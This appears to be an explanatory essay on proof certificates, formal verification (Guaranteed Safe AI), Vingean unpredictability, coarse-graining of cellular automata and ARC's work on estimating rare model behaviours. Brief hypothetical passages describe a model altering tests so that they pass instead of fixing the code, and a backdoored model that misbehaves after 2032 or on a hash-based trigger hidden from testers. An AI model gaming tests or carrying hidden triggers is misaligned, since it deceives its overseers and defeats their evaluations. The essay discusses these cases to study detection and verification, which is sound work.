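A proof of this needs only two lines. The first is the clause "a". To test it, the checker assumes that a is false. The formula's first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false. This is a contradiction, so a must be true, and the checker adds "a" to the formula. The second line is the empty clause, which means that the formula is now contradictory without any further assumption. With a true, the third clause forces c to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so this line is also correct.

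The checker only follows forced values. It doesn't need the solver's reasons for choosing those lines, and it can be much simpler than the solver. The common DRAT format also permits lines that don't follow from the formula, if a simple test shows that they can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For instance, a solver can use such lines to exploit symmetry.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

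The best-known example of such a certificate is a proof that the positive whole numbers can't be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) gave the proof in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, answering a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. A division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

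Each number has a variable that is true if the number is in one group and false if it is in the other. Each triple produces two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the three variables to be true, and the other requires at least one to be false. The formula for the numbers up to 7,825 has 18,944 clauses. One program split it into a million cases and then split each case further, and another tried to solve the pieces. This took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores.

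A program can check the division for 7,824 in a second. The proof that there is none for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how they split the problem. Anyone can use it to recreate the full proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check that proof in about 16,000 more.

Checking the negative answer took nearly as long as finding it, but the check let people trust the result. To make the search faster, Heule and colleagues tuned several constants by hand, which reduced the estimated time from 300,000 hours to 35,000. A sceptic doesn't need to understand why those constants work, only to trust the checker and the program that translates the question into a formula. That program is 19 lines long, so a person can check it by reading it.

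Once we fix which group 2,520 is in, every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 together in one group, and 625 and 7,800 together in the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go in either group. But it took a huge computation to show that those four numbers must be placed this way, and nobody knows whether there is a proof short enough for a person to read.

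### Mathematics written by AI in 2026

AI companies tested the same division of labour on a much larger scale in 2026. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such arguments are hard to check without experts. By August the company was publishing certificates for its proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on ten open problems, including the existence of non-sofic groups and new bounds on how densely spheres can be packed. A model found the arguments and then translated each into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the published files don't contain "sorry", the word Lean users write where a step has no proof yet.

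On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company planned to publish more Lean versions as they became available.

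If a result in this release has a Lean proof, the reader only has to check the formal statement, as with the Riemann hypothesis, and make sure that the proof uses no unusual axioms. Otherwise a specialist has to read the argument, and checking hundreds of manuscripts this way takes many specialists. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* noted at the time that mathematicians had yet to assess the results.

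Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show how the proof was produced. OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Engadget, would treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. Simon Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, remarked that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems its model had failed to solve before the August release. Both concerns matter for judging what the model can do, but they don't affect whether a checked theorem is true.

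### Claims that may have no short certificate

Complexity theory also limits certificates, because some correct answers may have no short proof. Problems in NP are guaranteed to have short proofs only for their "yes" answers, and most theorists believe that in every proof format, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof. Armin Haken proved this for resolution, a simple format, in 1985. He showed that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to prove that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon in each. DRAT, a stronger format, has short proofs of the same fact. Nobody has proved that any formulas require very long DRAT proofs, and nobody has found a way to keep DRAT proofs short in general.

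Heule and colleagues consider the extreme possibility that, for any number of groups, a division that avoids Pythagorean triples eventually becomes impossible, but the shortest proof grows extremely fast with the number of groups. The general statement might then be true even though ZFC can't prove it.

Claims about plans are often harder to certify than claims about formulas. The claim "Whatever the weather does, this plan can still keep the town dry" alternates between "for every" and "there is", like the questions in PSPACE. The obvious certificate lists a response to every sequence of weather, and the list doubles in length with each day that may be rainy or dry. A short certificate must exploit some regularity in the problem, as a loop invariant does. If PSPACE is larger than NP, some true claims of this kind have no short certificate.

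A checker that can ask questions is more powerful than one that can only read a certificate. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a prover can convince a fast checker of any true claim in PSPACE by answering random questions, and that the checker will almost certainly reject a false one. But the prover may need exponential time to work out the answers.

A designer can make a search return only results that it can certify. The search may then return nothing even though an acceptable result exists.

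### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is an ambitious attempt to apply these ideas to AI. This position paper, whose authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that powerful AI systems should have three additional components.

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
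- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

For the floodgates, the world model would predict the river's level from the rainfall and the position of the gates. The specification might require the water in the town to stay below a set height, and the verifier would have to prove that a proposed schedule meets this requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a verifier that checks only the system's output. The AI that proposes the schedule can therefore be a neural network that nobody understands, and it can search freely as long as people accept only schedules that pass the check.

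"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models by how much safety each would provide. A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody can inspect, ranks near the bottom. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The highest level needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Necula's rules about memory are close to this level, since they concern only what happens inside the computer. Human behaviour is too complicated to model precisely, so the paper suggests allowing for a range of things that people might do and requiring the proof to cover each of them.

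Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, had gone further in 2023, arguing that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They envisioned building the requirement for proofs into hardware, so that chips would run only certified AI programs and machines that synthesise DNA would work only when given a proof of safety.

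Existing results are much more modest. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a neural network that had learned to add numbers. His group's software extracted the network's method as a Python program. The group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that never appeared in training. Engineers have also verified aircraft controllers and chip designs for arithmetic, and programs now routinely check research mathematics. None of this comes close to a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system that acts in the outside world.

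### Does the proof describe the world?

A proof can show that a specification follows from a world model, but not that the model is accurate or that the specification captures what people want. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA engineers used software to exhaustively check part of its navigation design for errors. The check was useful, but it could not rule out a failure caused by the parachute, the Martian wind or a faulty transistor.

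An adequate model is a very long way off for some of the dangers that worry researchers most. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need a model of what the sequence can do in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple bacterium. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that people would have to measure, because nobody can deduce them from physical laws.

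The specification has similar problems. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. There is also a practical problem for someone who uses a chatbot over the internet, because they can check a proof about a program but can't tell whether that program is producing the answers.

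Dalrymple and colleagues reply, among other things, that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee correspondingly. If the model has probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound falls quickly as n grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is about 37% after a thousand steps.

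They also argue that an AI system could be very dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This doesn't seem to follow. A plan that succeeds one time in ten can be a serious threat, but a guarantee has to cover the other nine cases and every other plan the verifier accepts. Even if an AI has an accurate model of the world, the model may not be in a form that people can audit.

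Their best reply is that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a proof with explicit assumptions to a test with hidden ones, but it justifies calling the outcome guaranteed only if "guaranteed" means "guaranteed if the model is right".

### What the restrictions cost

Another objection is that verifiable systems will be less capable, so people will build other ones. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that anyone who used such tools instead of generally capable AI could not compete. Gumbau Mezquita describes a similar conflict between safety and generality, on the theoretical grounds discussed earlier.

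A language in which every program ends necessarily leaves out some useful programs, and it can make others much longer. Blum proved in 1967 that for any such language and any computable limit on the extra length, some function has a program in an ordinary language that is shorter by more than that limit. The theorem doesn't show that this happens with functions people care about, and mathematicians have written a large part of their subject in Lean even though it requires programs to end.

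Verification can also make a system more efficient. Necula reports that his proof-carrying filters for network traffic ran faster than comparable filters built by other methods. Once the host had checked the proof, it didn't have to keep checking the program while it ran.

The drawbacks are also quite different if designers restrict only which results they accept. The model behind OpenAI's Lean proofs is general, and nobody had to make it predictable before using it for mathematics. People gave up only the results they couldn't check, which is a small loss in mathematics because a theorem has a precise statement and an unproved claim can wait. A company that wants an AI to negotiate a contract or run a hospital ward has no formal criterion for success and often can't wait for a proof. If it accepted only certified results, it would lose most of what the system can offer.

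## Predicting the kind of result instead of the result itself

A company that can't get a certificate for a plan may still be able to make a coarse prediction of what a search will produce. People rely on coarse predictions every day, often about what someone more skilled than they are will do.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the streets.

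His other example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any given position, he would guess the same move for either of them, the one that looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes only how he expects the game to end, which is in a position that Kasparov has won.

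Some readers of the post objected, correctly, that a predictable outcome doesn't require intelligence. One pointed out that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, though everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole. Another compared Kasparov to a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20°C knows what the temperature will be, but not when the heating will switch on. A third reader explained that the pinball differs from the chess player in one respect. Anyone who knows how likely the ball is to go left or right at each bumper can work out where it ends up. Similar probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict the result, because the prediction also depends on knowing that he is trying to win.

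Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, makes this last point precise. Vingean uncertainty is what people have when they think about a program more capable than themselves and become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of their final outcome. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who planned a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. An editor rejected the story, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

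Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers didn't play that well, so they couldn't predict every move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the necessary qualification "without machine aid", since a second copy of the program would be a good predictor. It also concludes that an AI system building its own successor has to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety, but the chess argument supports this only for exact actions.

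Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show how the second half can also be true. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 and he has no idea which is best, he can give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random with these probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

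The same is true of a safe with a three-digit code. An onlooker who doesn't know the code gives each digit a 10% chance at every press, whether the person at the safe is the owner or a thief guessing at random. But the owner opens the safe every time, and the thief one time in a thousand. The onlooker knows that the owner's digits fit the lock, but the probabilities for single digits don't include this. In chess, the equivalent of the code follows from the rules and the position, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work it out. He would then know Deep Blue's move exactly and no longer confuse it with RandomBlue's.

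A surprising move also means something different depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that he missed, and his prospects are worse than he believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises*, also from 2008, draws the same contrast between the creative unpredictability of an intelligent player and the noise of a random number generator.

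Arbital mentions an exception for very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, for example, many people know the best play, so no program can surprise them by playing better.

### What a criterion guarantees

Yudkowsky has to infer what his friend and Kasparov are trying to do. The criterion of a search program is part of its code, so anyone who can read the code can be more exact. Suppose that the program never returns a candidate unless that candidate has met the criterion. For any property of the result, there are three cases:

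- If every candidate that meets the criterion has the property, the result will have it.
- If no candidate that meets the criterion has the property, the result will lack it.
- If some have it and some don't, the criterion leaves the property open.

In the first two cases, the prediction holds regardless of the search's order or running time, as long as the search returns something. It doesn't hold for a program that gives up after an hour and returns the best candidate that failed. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of prediction, because the prediction relies on knowing that the program tests every candidate before returning it.

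Suppose a haulage firm searches 1,000 delivery plans for those that get the lorry there by noon on at most 40 litres of fuel, and 12 plans meet this criterion. The firm knows without looking at any plan that whatever the search finds will get the lorry there on time, because the criterion requires it. But 5 of the 12 plans cross a protected area, which the criterion doesn't rule out.

Whether the chosen plan crosses the protected area depends on the order in which the search tries the plans. If the order is random, the chance is 5 in 12, or about 42%. If the search tries the shortest routes first, and those run through the protected area, the chosen plan may be certain to cross it. Statistics about the whole list can also mislead, because the search can't return most of the plans on it. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 plans cross the area, that is only 5% of the list, well below the 42% chance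 for a search in random order.

The firm can add "does not cross the protected area" to the criterion, which leaves seven plans and guarantees that none of them crosses it. But people can rule out only the side effects they have thought of and know how to test for, and the criterion leaves the rest open. For example, three of the seven plans might pass a school just as the children are leaving. In Bostrom's scenario, the criterion guarantees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but leaves open what happens to the solar system.

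A guarantee also covers only what the test checks. If the firm's software estimates arrival times from last year's traffic, the criterion guarantees an estimated arrival by noon, but the lorry may actually arrive later.

Working out what a criterion implies can itself be hard. If the criterion is a formula, there may be no short proof that every solution has a given property. In other cases the deduction is easy even though the exact result is hard to predict. For example, the simplex method must return an optimum, so any fast algorithm for linear programming can find the objective value of its result, though not which optimum the simplex method will reach if there are several.

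Some properties that the criterion does not require are still likely because most good solutions share them. Arbital's example is a well-designed alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. An engineer who found metal pipes and superconducting cables in it could guess that the pipes have to keep their shape and that the cables carry power. This reasoning can be sound, but it only shows that a property is likely, whereas a property the criterion requires is guaranteed.

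### The best of many candidates

Many searches draw candidates, score them all and return the one with the highest score, without requiring a minimum score. We can use simple arithmetic to predict how the result will rank among the candidates the search could have drawn.

A candidate's rank is the share of all possible candidates that score lower. Suppose the search draws N candidates independently and ties are rare enough to ignore. If it drew one more, each of the N + 1 candidates would be equally likely to have the highest score. The extra one would therefore beat the best of the first N with probability 1/(N + 1) and score lower with probability N/(N + 1). This second probability is the expected rank of the best of N. It is 50% for one draw, 90% for nine and 99% for 99. Increasing the number of draws about tenfold, from 99 to 999, raises the expected rank by less than one percentage point.

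The formula works for any kind of candidate and any way of scoring, but it gives only the rank. If nearly all candidates score about 50 out of 100, the best of 99 may score only 51. To predict the score, one has to know how the scores are distributed.

Rank also gives no information about anything the score leaves out, and a larger N can make an unscored side effect more likely. Suppose the haulage firm draws plans at random and returns the fastest, and that the fastest 1% of all possible plans cross the protected area while the rest avoid it. The best of N draws crosses the area unless all N miss that 1%, which has probability 0.99^N. The chance of crossing is therefore 1% with one draw, 63% with 99 and 95% with 300. As N grows, the firm can predict more confidently that its plan will be fast, but a side effect that is rare among the candidates becomes close to certain in the result.

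### Grouping the cells of an automaton

A cellular automaton has no criterion to reason from, and according to Wolfram's thesis many automata have no shortcut for predicting their behaviour either. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld objected in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that this matters only to someone who wants every detail, and that physicists usually need much less. They therefore looked for simpler automata that would correctly predict the large-scale behaviour of complicated ones. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) describes their method in full.

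1. Divide the row of cells into blocks of N neighbouring cells. If each cell is 0 or 1, a block has 2^N possible contents.
2. Choose a table that gives each possible content a value. At least two contents must share a value, since otherwise nothing has become simpler, and they must not all share the same one.
3. Run the automaton for N steps. A cell can affect only its neighbours in one step, so the new content of a block depends only on the old contents of that block and the blocks on either side.
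4. Check whether the new value of a block always depends only on the old values of those three blocks. If two sets of three blocks have the same values but lead to different new values, the attempt fails, and one has to try another table or another N.

When the attempt succeeds, the values follow a cellular automaton rule of their own, and one step of this coarse rule covers N steps of the original. Israeli and Goldenfeld required the coarse rule to be exactly right at every step, for every possible starting row.

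Rule 184, for example, is a simple model of single-lane traffic. A 1 is a car, a 0 is empty road, and a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. If the cells are grouped into blocks of two, the value of each block can be the number of cars in it. The coarse rule then follows empty road, flowing traffic and jams without tracking individual cars.

Rule 146 is a better test than Rule 184, which is not very complicated, because it produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The resulting coarse rule was Rule 128, a very simple rule under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1.

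Suppose three neighbouring cells have all just become 1. The three combinations that produced them overlap, so each one starts with the last two cells of the one before. After 001, the next combination would have to be 010 or 011, and both give 0. After 100, the only combination that gives a 1 is 001, so the cell after that would be 0. That leaves only 111 three times, so three 1s in a row can only come from five. Going back two more steps, the five can only come from seven, and the seven from nine, which is three full blocks.

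This gives a shortcut. A run of 1,000 ones loses one cell at each end in every step, so exactly 200 are left after 400 steps, whatever the other cells contain.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 elementary automata. The other 16 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants of these that swap left with right, 0 with 1, or both. Rule 30 is the standard example of an automaton without a shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed on these 16 only because they lacked computing power.

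Israeli and Goldenfeld had tried every two-valued table only for blocks of up to four cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of up to seven cells on an ordinary laptop. There are 2^128 such tables for seven cells, but their program discards most of them early, much as a SAT solver does. It found 56 new pairs of an automaton and a coarse rule, but none for the 16 automata that earlier attempts had failed to coarse-grain. Whether those 16 can be coarse-grained at all was still an open question.

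### How much the 240 successes prove

The figure of 240 includes some predictions that hardly anyone would want. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, never produces the pattern 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. If the block 01010 has the value 1 and all other blocks of five cells have the value 0, the coarse rule is that everything is 0 from the first step on. This prediction is correct, but Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. Many of Song and Grochow's new pairs are of this kind too.

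Rule 146 is a more interesting case, but nobody has proved that it lacks a shortcut, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it only "potentially" irreducible. Their best example that has been proved universal is an automaton with 14 values per cell, designed by Albert and Culik. When its cells are grouped in pairs, it has a coarse rule with four values under which nothing ever changes. This coarse rule correctly predicts where three kinds of lasting structure will stay, but leaves out the rest of the computation. Albert and Culik left some entries of the rule table empty, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them by having the cell keep its value, which can only have made a coarse rule easier to find.

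They also claim more broadly that almost every automaton has a coarse rule if the blocks are large enough. The table that gives the next content of a block grows enormously with N, but it is very regular because it always follows from the same short rule for single cells. Even with blocks of two cells, they found coarse rules for about a third of the elementary rules. When they tried random automata with four values per cell, as many as a block of two cells has, they found coarse rules for about one in 16 million. They have not proved the broader claim, and part of their numerical evidence counts trivial predictions that some pattern never appears.

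### What the coarse rule loses

Coarse-graining can discard two kinds of information, one of which is differences between blocks that disappear on their own. Under Rule 146, for instance, there are two pairs of six-cell blocks in which swapping one block for the other has no long-term effect on the row. Merging each pair reduces the 64 possible blocks to 62 without losing anything that matters later.

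Other differences do affect how the original automaton evolves. The step from Rule 146 to Rule 128 assigns the value 0 to seven of the eight possible blocks. When Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one of these seven blocks with another in a starting row, the effects spread through the original automaton without limit, but the coarse rows stayed the same. A coarse rule can be of a simpler type than the original only if it discards this kind of information.

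The loss can be nearly total. If the starting row is random, one block in eight contains 111. After three steps, a block has the value 1 only if it and both its neighbours had the value 1 at the start, which is true of one block in 512. After six steps, the proportion falls to one in 32,768. The coarse rows soon consist almost entirely of 0s, while the original automaton goes on producing complicated patterns. The prediction is therefore of little use for studying those patterns, even though it is correct for every block.

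If coarse-graining removes only the differences that die out, the coarse rule is as complicated as the original. Rule 110 has such a coarse rule, with 63 values for blocks of six cells. It reproduces everything that Rule 110 does in the long run, so questions that are undecidable for Rule 110 are undecidable for the coarse rule too. Each coarse step covers six ordinary ones, but finding out what happens a trillion steps later still requires going through the coarse steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore call a system predictable only if it is decidable itself or has a coarse rule that is.

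People also can't freely choose what to predict, because they can use only the tables that work for the automaton. Someone who wants to know whether a dangerous pattern will appear may find that every such table gives it the same value as harmless patterns.

Finding a workable table is also a search, and sometimes a long one. Song and Grochow show that the problem is in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. They leave open whether it is among the hardest problems in that class. The length of a search can depend heavily on the order in which the program tries the blocks. For one pair of rules, with blocks of seven cells, their program needed about 1.35 million comparisons in one order, but only 60 when it happened to start with the block 1010101.

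### When the score is known but not the method

People who train AI systems find scores the easiest coarse feature to predict, because training selects for high scores. But we may learn little from a score about how a system obtained it. Suppose a model has to make a faulty program pass a set of tests. It can repair the program or alter the tests. If the only criterion is that the tests pass, both options satisfy it, so the criterion doesn't determine which one the model chooses.

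Somebody might predict that the model will pass the tests in 80 of 100 such tasks. The prediction would be correct whether the model repaired all 80 programs or repaired 4 and altered the tests for the other 76.

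## Predicting with probabilities, from samples or from structure

People can estimate how likely a model is to alter the tests instead of repairing the program, even if they don't know how the model works. They inspect its work on randomly chosen tasks, and the share in which it altered the tests is their estimate for the next task of the same kind.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Suppose a program has probability p of some behavior, such as altering the tests, on a random input. We can estimate p by running the program on N independent random inputs and taking the fraction of runs in which the behavior occurs.

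A single run, counted as 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, so the average squared error of the estimate is at most 1/(4N). If the estimate is wrong by more than e with probability δ, the average squared error is at least δe², so δ is at most 1/(4Ne²). For a 95% chance of being within one percentage point (e = 0.01, δ = 0.05), 50,000 runs are enough.

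Wassily Hoeffding proved a sharper bound in 1963, under which ln(2/δ)/(2e²) runs are enough, or about 18,400 in this example. A fairly modest increase, to about 72,500 runs, reduces the chance of a larger error to one in a million, but each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs.

These formulas don't depend on any property of the program, so the bound is the same even if the program is very long or computationally irreducible. Undecidability isn't a problem either if the tester sets a time limit and counts "did not finish within an hour" as a possible outcome.

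Sampling, though, takes thousands of runs to predict one more, so it isn't a shortcut. It is worthwhile if people will use the program far more often than they test it, or if real runs can do harm that trial runs can't. It also needs something random to sample, so it doesn't work on Goldbach's search.

### Events too rare to sample

An event with a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each run has a 99.9% chance, or (1 − 10^-6)^1000, of not happening in a thousand runs. It takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 100 million to estimate its probability to within roughly 10%. If a thousand runs go by without the event, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.3%. A model that handles ten million requests a day could still produce up to about 30,000 such events daily.

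Rare events can also become common when circumstances change. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives an example in *Low probability estimation* (2025). A model checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet. Until then it behaves exactly as its makers want, and after that it does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but an intelligent model might detect other details that don't fit. Cryptography can make the trigger even harder to find. A model might misbehave only on inputs that a hash function (quick to compute but hard to reverse) turns into a long string of zeros, and testers may be unable to find a single such input.

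Importance sampling can help with some rare events. It draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose an alarm goes off only if 20 switches are all on, and each is independently on with probability 1/2. The chance is 2^-20, a little under one in a million. If the tester instead turns each switch on with probability 0.9, the alarm goes off in about 12% of runs. The tester counts each alarm as (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 0.0000078, which is the probability of all 20 switches being on under the real distribution divided by their probability under the new one. On average, the estimate equals 2^-20, and a thousand runs give a good estimate. But the tester has to know which switch settings make the alarm more likely.

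Hilton and Gabriel Wu compared several methods of estimating the probability of a rare event in small language models with one to four layers. The event was the model ranking a certain word, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. They chose words for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the word more likely, did best, and plain sampling was among the worst.

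Another of their methods, which came in between, splits the numbers that the model computes just before choosing a word into two parts. It then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run, so a thousand runs provide a million artificial ones. The method is valid only if the two parts are roughly independent, which is an assumption about the model's structure.

### Three conditions and 10^18 runs

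ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how much sampling such knowledge can save. Suppose a detector classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if the output meets three conditions, each of which holds with probability 10^-6. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10^-18. Someone who sees only the detector's classifications needs about 10^18 runs to estimate that probability, while someone who knows how the detector works can estimate each condition's probability from a million runs and multiply the results, using about three million runs in all.

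That estimate would be rough, because a one-in-a-million condition turns up about once in a million runs and may not turn up at all. With 100 million runs for each condition, each probability would be accurate to within about 10%, and the total number of runs would still be a tiny fraction of 10^18.

Fewer runs are enough only if the conditions are independent. Suppose they have a common cause that makes all three hold together once in a billion runs. A catastrophe is then a billion times more likely than estimated, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal it. Evidence of independence therefore has to come from an analysis of the model and the detector.

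A mechanistic estimate is one deduced from a program's structure. ARC has no formal definition of it, but an example shows how it differs from sampling. Suppose a program takes n-bit inputs, and a simple argument from its structure gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The program then outputs 1 on a hundred inputs in a row. Sampling now gives an estimate close to 1. The mechanistic estimate rises only to 100/2^n, because those hundred outputs are known but there is no known reason for the others to be similar. If the program really does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and a mechanistic estimator needs that explanation before it can give the right answer.

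Mechanistic estimates can also be wrong. Suppose each variable in the formula "(a and b) and (b and c)" is independently true with probability 1/2. Each bracket is then true with probability 1/4, and multiplying gives 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because b appears in both brackets. An explanation would include this repetition.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be an architecture, such as a neural network with a fixed layout, and let θ be its parameters, such as the network's weights. M takes a context c and an input x, and returns a number. For a given c, the estimator has to estimate M's average output over random values of x. In the programming example, c could be the task and x the random choices the model makes while working on it.

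According to the matching sampling principle, every architecture M has an estimator G that works for all parameters. For every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ itself, such that G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε above zero:

1. G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of M.
2. The squared difference between G's estimate and the true average over x, averaged over random contexts c, is at most ε² times the variance of M's output over x, also averaged over c.
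3. G is mechanistic.

Sampling with 1/ε² runs takes the same time, up to a constant, and has the same expected squared error. Without the third condition, G could therefore sample, and the principle would be of little interest.

The principle uses contexts so that π can't contain the answer for G to copy out, as it could if there were only one average to estimate. With 300-bit contexts there are 2^300 averages, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as θ, so π has to describe something that helps with most of them. But the principle can't require accuracy in every context, because the context might be the text of a program that M then runs. Since π doesn't depend on c, G would have to handle even the hardest program without any explanation of it.

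In one special case, M is a universal Turing machine that takes the text of any Turing machine as θ and runs it for at most a million steps. The principle then implies that a single estimator can handle every such machine, provided it has an explanation of that machine. ARC points out that this special case would imply the general one, because any other architecture can be rewritten as a Turing machine.

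This doesn't conflict with the halting problem, because every run is stopped after at most a million steps. It also doesn't require G to find very rare outputs. Suppose a machine outputs 1 on one of its 2^300 inputs and 0 on all the others. An estimate of 0 is off by 2^-300, which is well within the permitted error unless ε is extremely small, and sampling would give the same estimate.

In a bolder version, the context is the text of a random machine, and G gets no explanation. G's estimate would then have to approach the right average for every machine as G got more time, so G would presumably have to search for each machine's structure on its own.

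ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. The cause may be that the circuit uses the same inputs in several places, as in the formula with the repeated b, and an explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations lead to a 1. The explanation then only has to list the bits that matter, and G can try all 1,024 combinations. If G has time to try only 512, it can assume that half of the rest lead to a 1, but its error will then be only somewhat smaller than a sampler's. This is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general, although it expects to do much better on programs with a lot of structure.

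The argument makes the principle plausible but doesn't prove it. Both examples have causes that a person can describe in a sentence, but the principle is that a short enough explanation exists for every program.

### Passing a distribution through a random network

ARC's best evidence so far comes from networks with no structure to explain. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the average output of networks with randomly drawn weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary feedforward network. Each had n neurons per layer, and most used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The inputs were independent and followed the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

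Their method uses summary figures called cumulants to work out how the numbers in each layer are distributed, without running any input through the network. The first-order cumulants are the means. The second-order ones are the variances and the covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

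1. Start with the inputs, whose means are 0 and whose variances are 1. All other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. The new cumulants follow exactly from the old ones.
3. Apply the ReLU rule. A formula gives the new cumulants as an infinite sum, and the method keeps only the most important terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, multiply by the final weights, and return the means.

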